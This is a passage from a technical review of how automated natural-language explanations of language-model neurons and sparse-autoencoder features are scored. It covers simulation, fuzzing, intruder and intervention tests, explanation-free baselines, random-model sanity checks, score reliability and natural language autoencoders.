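All of these scores concern when a unit fires. OpenAI acknowledged that its method left out the effects of that firing. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Fires on full stops" would be accurate either way, but an engineer could not tell from it what would change if the neuron were switched off.

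OpenAI did devise a test of such effects, called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht set out. A researcher replaces the neuron's real activations with the ones the scorer predicted and measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move. The researcher then replaces the real activations with their average and measures the movement again. The score is

1 − (movement with predicted activations / movement with average activations)

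A score of 1 means that replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions doesn't change the model's output, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than a constant. The test took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly reported correlations, which it had found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues doubted that substitute, so in the second half of their audit they tested the causal role of neurons. One experiment starts from the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such swaps on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, common concepts that covered about 80,000 explanations. For each concept, they compared the neurons selected using GPT-4's explanations and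 scores with an equal number chosen at random.

On most tasks, the neurons picked by explanation changed the answers no more often than the random ones did. Only those picked for numbers did better than chance. Neurons picked because they fired on the concept and not on other words had far more effect. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent by this criterion accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. So some neurons did matter to these tasks and could be found from their activations, but the explanations failed to identify them. Inaccurate descriptions of when neurons fire may explain much of the poor result.

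The experiments also suggest a limit on explaining neurons one at a time. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one explains little of what the model does.

Paulo and colleagues offer intervention scoring as a way to grade claims about effects. They let the target model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature artificially active. The scorer then measures how probable the explanation is in light of each continuation. The score is the average of

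log p(explanation | altered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)

If the alteration makes "words about reputation" a ten times more probable description of the text, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. The score is a difference in log-probability, so it can exceed 1, and 0.5 does not represent chance. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

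Explanations scored higher when paired with their own features than with random ones, and features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One such feature makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description based on the texts that activate it. But the experiment shows only what the feature does when researchers force it on, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

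Others describe units by their outputs from the start. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) cites 2025 work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who write a feature's description from the changes it causes when they use it to steer the model, then score the description on how well it predicts those changes. Listing the words that a feature makes more likely also provides evidence and takes less computation. EleutherAI calculated this list by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that the model uses to choose its next word. The list for its pronoun feature contained "her", "she" and "herself", and the explainer used it to correct a vague first attempt.

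Paulo and colleagues expect output-based descriptions to hold up better as models become more capable. Describing what activates a feature deep inside a model requires the explainer to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, while describing the feature's effect may only require noticing that certain words become more common. However, an auditor can't learn from "promotes gendered pronouns" which texts activate the feature. He and colleagues report separate input and output scores, which at least distinguishes claims about what activates a feature from claims about its effect.

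### Whose fault is a low score?

A simulation score of 0.2 might mean that the explainer missed an obvious pattern, that the scorer used a good explanation poorly, or that the unit has no pattern that fits in a sentence. A researcher cannot tell from the score alone which part of the process to fix.

Low scores are sometimes due to the explainer. Lee and colleagues kept the neurons and the scorer the same and changed only how they presented the excerpts to the explainer. They showed GPT-3.5 ordinary text followed by a list of the most active words, instead of OpenAI's hard-to-read list of tokens and numbers. The average simulation score rose from 0.172 to 0.212, and their own blind ratings of the explanations rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the change made no significant difference. *NeuronScope* (2026) also reports higher correlations after replacing a single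 attempt at an explanation with a process that separates a neuron's different uses and revises the explanation against the neuron's activations.

The choice of examples can matter more than the prompt. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the strongest examples of one feature, it described buffers that separate or protect things. That explanation scored 0.80 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. Examples from the feature's whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation based on them scored 0.95 and 0.93. For a feature about food, the strongest examples worked better. The explanation based on them scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range led to a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57 and 0.54.

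Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. Given the same explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Vague wording adds to the problem because the scorer has to guess what an explanation covers, and two scorers may guess differently. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations. They also ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks.

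Some low scores are due to the units being explained. Atkinson and Feucht describe an OpenAI experiment that began with a random direction in one layer of GPT-2, had GPT-4 explain it, and then adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the scorer's predictions better. After several rounds, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The same explainer and scorer could produce much higher scores with better-suited units. But the procedure optimised the directions for the simulation score itself, so it would also have favoured directions whose descriptions were too broad in ways the test rarely detects.

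Finally, the score may depend on which passages are in the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the test changes, and near 0 if a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor. The table gives their results for a small model, Pythia-160M, when they changed one part of the process at a time.

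| Score | New draw of passages | Different explainer | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Purity | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

With a new sample of passages from the same body of text, no score came near 0.5, and a larger model gave results at least as poor. Simulation and detection scores stayed stable, as they should, when only the wording of an explanation changed. Fuzzing scores did not, which counts against using fuzzing alone despite its good agreement with human ratings. Average scores hid most of this instability because some features' scores rose while others fell. For every score except fuzzing, the ten top-scoring features on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, so choosing features by such a ranking largely selects those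 that scored well by luck.

Comparisons between kinds of SAE have the same weakness. In simulation on Pythia-160M, which passages were drawn accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. The experiments used one scorer and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact shares may not carry over to other setups. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws of passages before attributing a difference in scores to the SAE.

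### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose avoid part of the attribution problem by scoring the feature without an explanation. They show an evaluator five short passages, each with some tokens marked. The feature fires on four of them, and the marks show where. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and its marks are random. The evaluator has to pick out the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 20 per cent.

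The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the four genuine passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on only one in seven. Most of these features therefore have a pattern that a person can recognise. A low simulation or detection score for such a feature is more likely to be caused by the explainer, the scorer or the sample of passages than by the feature itself.

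Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. The recorded activations determine the right answer, so the agreement between Claude and people means that they could solve the task for the same features, whereas essay markers and machines can agree because both reward length. Human scores were mostly higher than Claude's, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. The choice of evaluator still matters, since a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human scores.

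Scores from the new intruder test, which leaves out the explanation, matched human results no better than fuzzing scores did. On the 105 features, Paulo and Belrose found that the human results correlated at 0.77 with ordinary fuzzing scores, 0.75 with a language model's intruder scores and 0.48 with detection scores. The intruder test's advantage is that researchers don't have to decide how to prompt an explainer or how long its answer should be.

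The test also measures whether a feature is interpretable rather than whether an explanation is accurate. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the passages on which it fires from those on which it does not, even if nobody can put the difference into words. That suits a comparison of two SAEs, but it can't show that a particular explanation is accurate, because an easily recognised feature can still have a false description. The random marks may also let an evaluator find the intruder without understanding what the other four passages have in common, for example if those four have marks on nouns and the intruder has them on "of" and "the".

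In a variation on the test, all five passages activated the same feature, but one activated it at a different strength. If each feature stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, nobody could pick out that passage more than 20 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51 per cent of the time when four passages came from the top tenth of the activations and one from the bottom tenth. Passages that activate a feature weakly therefore often differ from those that activate it strongly, so a description based on the strongest passages may not fit the rest.

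This test still works poorly for features that are easier to describe by their outputs. An evaluator would have little chance of finding the intruder among the passages that activate EleutherAI's pronoun feature, so the feature would look uninterpretable.

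## Baselines that show when a score says nothing about the explanation

A prediction test assumes that the scorer needs the explanation to answer the questions. Researchers can check this by withholding the explanation or substituting a wrong one. They can also replace the target model with a random network, change settings that should not affect the score, or run the test on units whose correct description they already know.

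### Answering without reading

Chen studied how the software behind Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs chooses which tokens to mark for the scorer to judge. In a passage where the feature fires, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest in that passage. In a silent passage, where the feature doesn't fire, it marks arbitrary tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the firing passages, rounded up. That average includes the many active tokens below the 30 per cent threshold, so silent passages usually get more marks. For GPT-2 features, silent passages had 3.6 marks on average, against 1.9 for firing passages.

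Suppose the "stop" feature fires strongly on "stop" and weakly on the two tokens after it. Each firing passage then has three active tokens but only one mark. Since n is the number of active tokens, each silent passage gets three marks. Anyone who knows this can answer every question correctly by counting the marks, without knowing what the feature responds to.

Chen tried this on 1,001 stored runs covering 500 GPT-2 features. The rule takes n as input and outputs yes whenever the number of marks in a passage differs from n. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, while the language models that were given the explanations averaged 0.838. On 27 runs from Gemma, an open model from Google, the rule scored 0.981 and the language models 0.794.

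The scorers are not given n, so a rule that uses it has an advantage. Chen therefore tried a second rule, which uses only the marks in a run and answers yes when a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage. It scored 0.905 on the GPT-2 runs. Because Chen had chosen this rule after seeing the data, a further test fixed it in advance and applied it to 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against the language models' 0.844. On Gemma it scored 0.837, but 27 runs are too few to show that it beats 0.794. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the public version of the scoring software, which also reproduced the stored order of the passages in every run.

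A token's position in the passage is another clue to its activation. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation falls on the ninth token in 91 per cent of passages where the feature fires. A rule that predicts activity only on the ninth token has an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text, scored only 0.48 using the explanations for 49 features with passages cut this way.

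### How far the marks alone can go

Chen proves a limit on the balanced accuracy (BA) of any rule that uses only the marks:

BA ≤ ½(1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on firing passages and those on silent ones. Any yes-or-no property of a set of marks, such as "fewer than three marks", may be more common in one group than in the other, and TV is the largest such difference across all properties. It is 0 if every set of marks is equally common in both groups and 1 if no set of marks appears in both.

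Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing passages a rule accepts and the share of silent passages it rejects, which equals ½(1 + share of firing accepted − share of silent accepted). A rule that uses only the marks accepts the passages whose marks have some property, so the difference between the two accepted shares is at most TV, and balanced accuracy is at most ½(1 + TV).

Suppose a test has ten passages of each kind:

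| Marks in the passage | Firing passages | Silent passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |

The property that best separates the groups is "fewer than three marks", which nine firing passages and two silent ones have. TV is therefore 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and no rule based on the number of marks can score above ½(1 + 0.7) = 0.85. A scorer that reads the explanation and gets 0.85 does no better than the best rule that only counts marks.

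EleutherAI's current software no longer centres its passages by default, but a scorer can still usually tell firing passages from silent ones by their marks alone. The software always marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in a silent passage, but marks that token in only 4.3 per cent of firing passages. TV is therefore at least 0.957, and a rule that answers yes when the 25th token is unmarked scores 0.978.

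One remedy is to draw the marks for silent passages from the same distribution as those for firing ones. TV is then 0, so by the formula any rule that uses only the marks has an expected score of 0.5. Chen did this by giving each silent passage the marks of a firing passage of the same length.

### Do scorers use the clues?

With the matched marks, the counting rule's score dropped from 0.969 to 0.499. The score for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored scores, changed by only 0.001, so it did not come from the marks. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the clues. There is some evidence that a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, used position, because it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing passage if the ninth token was unmarked. Such passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate was only 4 points lower on them, which could be chance.

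Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every explanation-free rule on the same items and the score for a shuffled explanation does not. This standard is strict. Llama fails it because it scored below the counting rule on the original items, even though its score did not depend on the marks. A scorer can use the explanation, make some mistakes and still lose to a rule that exploits a flaw in the test. A score below the baseline therefore cannot show by itself whether the scorer used the explanation. Llama's case became clear only after Chen removed the clue.

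Clues in flawed items do more harm when a scorer is trained on those items. Chen trained a small language model on Neuronpedia's 17-token passages to predict which tokens activate a feature. Its predictions for new features correlated at 0.526 with the real activations. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83 per cent of that figure, presumably by using the position of the peak and the kinds of word that tend to activate features.

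None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the 17-token passages to 0.331 on passages cut at random points. But the features stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73), and a follow-up experiment indicated that the score dropped because the new passages were longer, not because the position clue was missing. Chen also rescored one published comparison, in which an SAE with 131,000 features had scored 0.03 higher in fuzzing than one with 16,000. Removing the mark clues changed that gap by 0.004.

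However, the evidence that rankings are safe is weak. Chen's rescoring did not reproduce the published gap, even with the original marks. Chen also planted a position clue in real data to check whether the ranking test could detect harm. The test detected no harm in 200 trials with the clue on half the features, but the clue had hardly changed the ranking, so nobody knows how well the test would detect a clue that changed it more.

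### Swapping in another feature's explanation

Shuffling the explanations tests directly whether the scorer uses them. Chen ran this test on 64-token passages cut at random points, where always predicting the centre token scores 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real explanation did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

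Chen found that two open models of Jev's type failed as scorers when given the explanations of 400 GPT-2 neurons from OpenAI's study. The models scored 0.012 and 0.000, no better than with shuffled explanations, while GPT-4 had scored 0.160 with the same explanations and passages. A researcher who had used only those two models might have blamed the explanations for the low scores.

The gap between real and shuffled scores can overstate how much an explanation contributes, because a wrong explanation misleads the scorer. Chen's trained model scored about 0.16 with shuffled explanations, compared with 0.438 when trained without any. The real explanations added 0.36 over shuffled ones but only 0.09 over none. Shuffling is useful for testing whether the scorer uses the explanations at all, while the comparison with no explanation measures how much they help.

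An explanation taken from a random feature is also an easy baseline to beat, since it usually concerns a different topic. "Year 2000 and 2001" would outscore nearly all such explanations despite being half false. Explanations from neighbouring features, or copies of the real explanation with one word changed, would test whether the scorer detects smaller errors.

Simulation scores need one more comparison because they pool the tokens of all the passages. A scorer can therefore raise the score by recognising which passages are active, without identifying which words in them activate the unit. On OpenAI's data, a predictor given only each passage's average activation would have scored 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Recognising active passages can be a legitimate part of the score, since a good explanation may identify them, but it does not show that the explanation picks out the right words.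 Chen gives a formula that separates the two parts. Of Jev's 0.331 on the random passages, 0.285 came from telling tokens apart within a passage and 0.045 from telling passages apart.

### Scrambling the model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same procedure for explaining and scoring features to different versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the learned parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. They trained SAEs on each version, had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE, and scored the explanations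 by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's. For the smallest, the random versions scored lower. This fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Fuzzing does not give high scores to everything. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues kept the trained model but fed it fresh random numbers for each token, so no word had the same representation twice. Scores dropped almost to chance. A scorer that relied on clues in the marks would probably have done well here too, so the high scores for random models must come from something else.

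That source may be real structure. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a list of describable properties, nearly all zero, such as "is the word 'stop'", and D turns the list into an activation. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and only the directions that represent its entries change. An SAE could find those directions, and "fires on the word 'stop'" would then be a true description of a feature in an untrained network. Real layers do more than one multiplication, but in experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with nonlinear steps also produced outputs with this kind of sparse structure.

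Their measurements support the idea that random networks contain simple features. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if the feature fires only on "stop" and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight words. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

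So the scores given to explanations of random networks may be accurate. The experiment gives little reason to doubt that a high fuzzing score is evidence about when a feature fires. But it undermines a further inference that researchers often want to make, that high average scores show an SAE has found what the model learned. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion in this way, and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

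Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each feature fires on an activation, and its decoder holds the features' directions. In one version, they kept each direction close to its random starting point throughout training. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the decoder and the level at which each feature starts to fire.

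GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE. It then judged whether each feature fired on each of 100 passages, 50 where it did and 50 where it did not. An ordinary trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one with nearly random directions scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The directions in that version were not entirely random, because training could move them. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the model in this experiment, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly point out that a given true feature has practically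 no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting point, but a partial match may be enough for a recognisable feature. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, and the explanation only has to predict when that happens.

The fixed random encoder is therefore the better test of explanation scores. Scores did fall on it, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Evidently only a minority of random firing patterns can be described, so the score can distinguish a learned encoder from a random one.

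Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that an SAE's features may be meaningful in groups rather than individually. They tested whether the five most relevant features together could identify a concept such as the sentiment of a review, and trained SAEs beat the best partly random ones by only 3 to 8 per cent. Even if features were meaningful in groups, that would not support explanation scores, which grade each feature separately.

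### Changing settings that should not matter

Validity requires reliability because a score's correlation with any stable property cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, a standard result in test theory. Van der Ben and colleagues tested features of Pythia-160M and found an intraclass correlation of 0.18 for detection scores across new draws of passages. A detection score from a single draw can therefore correlate at most √0.18, or about 0.42, with any fixed property of the features, including interpretability. The limit for fuzzing is 0.59. For simulation, the estimated intraclass correlation was slightly below zero, so a single draw would carry almost no information about which features are better.

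Averaging over several draws helps. The Spearman–Brown formula, also standard in test theory, gives the reliability of an average of k draws as

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the reliability of one draw. Fuzzing would need two draws to reach 0.5, the usual threshold for moderate reliability, and detection would need five. Simulation would need 27 even if its true reliability were 0.036, the top of the confidence interval.

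Van der Ben and colleagues also varied the source of the passages, using general web text, Wikipedia and computer code. Reliability was poor again, from 0.03 for simulation to 0.15 for detection. A low figure may be appropriate here, because a feature that responds to legal language may deserve different scores on court documents and on code. But two of the collections, the Pile and C4, consist largely of general web text, and their ten top-scoring features in simulation overlapped less than chance would predict.

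They measure such overlap as a multiple of chance. If two researchers each pick ten features at random from 250, their lists will share 0.4 features on average, or about 2 per cent of the features that appear on at least one list. Lists that share five features overlap by 5 out of 15, or 33 per cent, which is about 16 times chance. Rewording the explanations kept the overlap in the top ten above 40 times chance for simulation and detection, but drawing new passages did not.

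Average scores do not show these changes in ranking. For detection, the averages stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four collections. Comparing the wording of the explanations does not help either. Two measures of textual similarity stayed high even when the scores changed considerably, as one might expect, since such measures would rate "the word 'stop'" and "the word 'start'" as very similar.

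The choice of score can also affect which SAE looks best. On Pythia-160M, two SAE designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation, 0.10 in purity and 0.01 in fuzzing.

Scores may not always be this unstable. Chen compared halves of the test passages for 49 features and estimated that Jev's simulation scores were consistent enough to allow rank correlations of about 0.9 with another set of scores. The two studies used different models, SAEs and scorers, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters. But even Chen's scores were a poor way to choose between explanations of the same feature, which is how a laboratory uses scores when it keeps only the highest-scoring explanation. Most features had only two candidates, yet the highest-scoring one differed between the two halves of the passages 25 to 31 per cent of the time.

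### Functions with known descriptions

A reliable score can still be wrong, so researchers also need units whose true description they know. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some do arithmetic, some manipulate text (turning "apple" into "elppa", for example), and some return facts, such as the capital of a country. To imitate a neuron that responds to plants, they told the language model Vicuna-13B to answer 1 if a word was related to plants and 0 otherwise, and used the probability of a 1 as the activation. Across 140 such concepts, the average activation was 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones, so the imitation neurons mostly matched their descriptions.

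Many functions contain a complication. One returns the capital of any country outside Asia and "undefined" for countries in Asia. Others respond to either of two unrelated topics, as many real neurons do. The explainer can test any inputs before it writes a description. For numerical and text functions it also writes code, which the researchers run and compare with the original function. The best explainer failed on 48 per cent of the functions. It often found the general pattern but missed local exceptions.

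The choice of test items matters even when the answer is known. To grade a written description, Schwettmann and colleagues ask a language model which of three input-output pairs fits it. For "gives a country's capital", the choices might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, or ruby and red. If the function makes an exception for Asian countries, a description that omits the exception would still pass, because none of the three pairs involves an Asian country. The benchmark therefore has separate questions about exceptions.

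Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, an accurate explanation of an SAE feature may still not describe a feature the model itself uses.

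A scorer that accepts false descriptions of planted functions has a serious problem. But planted functions are usually tidier than anything in a trained model, so a scorer that rejects those descriptions may still fail on a real neuron with a dozen loosely related uses.

### Testing the formulas

Examples with known answers can also test the formula that turns predictions into a score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. The test contains six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table shows the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

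| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Both ÷ either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the "stop" example, recall misses the explanation that is too broad, and precision misses those that are too narrow. Only the last measure scores the correct answer higher than all the others.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 formulas, using units from image and language models. They started with a correct description and a list of the inputs that fit it. They removed a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too narrow, and doubled the list with random inputs to imitate one that is too broad. A formula passes if its score drops in both cases for more than 90 per cent of units. In a separate experiment, they scored correct and incorrect descriptions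 of units with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and measured how consistently the correct ones scored higher, on a scale from about 0 (guessing) to 1.

| Formula | Score fell when too narrow | Score fell when too broad | Preferred correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
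| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |

The usual formulas for detection and fuzzing (balanced accuracy and AUC) and for simulation (correlation on the strongest and random inputs) do badly here. Correlation did best of all the formulas when the inputs were a plain random sample, so the formula itself isn't the cause of simulation's poor result.

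The failures come mainly from units that rarely fire. For example, a feature might fire on 100 passages out of 100,000, and its explanation might fit those 100 plus another 100 on which the feature doesn't fire. Half of the passages the explanation fits are then false positives, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because it fits every passage where the feature fires and excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 where it doesn't. Its F1 score is 0.67 and its correlation is 0.71. This situation is usual for SAE features, which are designed to fire rarely.

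Better formulas require more scoring, because a plain random sample must be very large to include enough passages on which a rare feature fires, and the scorer has to read all of them. Oikarinen and colleagues also describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Correlation passes because it gives a half-wrong explanation a score of 0.71 instead of 1, but a laboratory that accepted every explanation above 0.7 would still accept that one.

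### What to report

These studies recommend that anyone who publishes explanation scores should do the following:

1. Report the best explanation-free rule on the same items beside each score. Chen's standard also requires a shuffled explanation to score no higher than that rule.
2. Remove known clues. Chen recommends cutting passages at random points and giving silent passages the same pattern of marks as firing ones. Researchers who recompute activations should also include the special token that marks the start of a text. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones.
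3. For simulation, report the part of the score that comes from telling tokens apart within a passage.
4. Include a random model or a partly random SAE. Heap and colleagues want this to be routine, along with a measure of how abstract the features are. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the random versions on the same data with the same settings, repeating the comparison with several random starting points, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.
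5. Repeat the test on several draws of passages. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the top-ranked features overlap by less than twice the chance level. They also ask for the name and size of the text collection, the number of passages and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, and the explainer's name and version.
6. Use a formula that penalises descriptions that are too broad as well as those that are too narrow, and score on passages that the explainer has not seen, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend.

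Some of these baselines take far more computing than others. An explanation-free rule needs almost none, and new draws need only more calls to the scorer. Each partly random SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor. Training one makes sense for a team claiming that its SAE has found what a model learned, but a team that wants to know whether one explanation fits one feature would learn more from shuffled explanations and fresh passages.

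## Scoring explanations by rebuilding the activation

An explanation of a single activation concerns one token of one text, so a scorer has no other activations to predict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead score such an explanation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Their system, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produced the explanation that mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written its rhyme. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

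### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reproduce it. An NLA is an autoencoder that compresses an activation into English. Its two parts both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer, which is the explainer, takes in an activation and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor, which is the scorer, reads only those snippets and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation.

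The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to describe a vector, and it contains one placeholder token. The activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the explanation, and a final learned step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Each NLA covers a single layer, which in Anthropic's experiments was usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model.

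Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the expression is the squared distance between them. Software first rescales the activations to the same overall size, so only their direction matters. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

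If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Perfect reconstructions would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Anthropic therefore begins with a "warm start", in which researchers cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. They train the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. Claude is given only the text, so its answers are guesses about the activation. After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

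The verbalizer and reconstructor then train together. As the verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from them. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction error is small, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss itself does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs ended up producing garbled text while their FVE rose.

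### From a good copy to a true description

Anthropic defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Anyone who takes a high reconstruction score as evidence that an explanation is accurate has to accept several premises:

1. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation well from the explanation.
2. It had no other information about that activation, so the explanation must contain some.
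3. The information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, as a human reader would understand them.
4. All the explanation's claims contribute to the reconstruction, not just a few of them.
5. A claim contributes because it is true.
6. An explanation that is right about what the activation contains is also right about what the model does with it.

The score measures the first premise, and the second follows from how the system works. The other four need separate evidence.

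A simple example shows why the third premise can fail. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" throughout its explanations, and the reconstructor reversed the swap before reading them. Every score would stay the same, but a person would read that a text about kennels was about cats. Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, that any consistent relabelling the reconstructor can undo leaves all reconstruction scores unchanged, so even a high score doesn't guarantee what a reader will learn from the explanation. The proof shows only that this could happen. The warm start and the penalty both make wholesale relabelling less likely, and experiments are needed to establish how far real NLAs drift from plain English.

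Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high score would not guarantee that an explanation is true, even if every word kept its usual meaning. Their example is the explanation that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The part about softening bad news describes what the state does. If someone replaced that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. A false claim that produced roughly the right activation would score as well as a true one.

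On this view, a high score supports a narrower conclusion, that the explanation distinguishes this activation from most others.

### The case for the method

Besides using the score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs in five settings where they could anticipate some of the information in an activation. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the explanations revealed more of this information as training went on. Some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 explanations improved from 83 to 86 per cent, so most of that ability was already present after the warm start.

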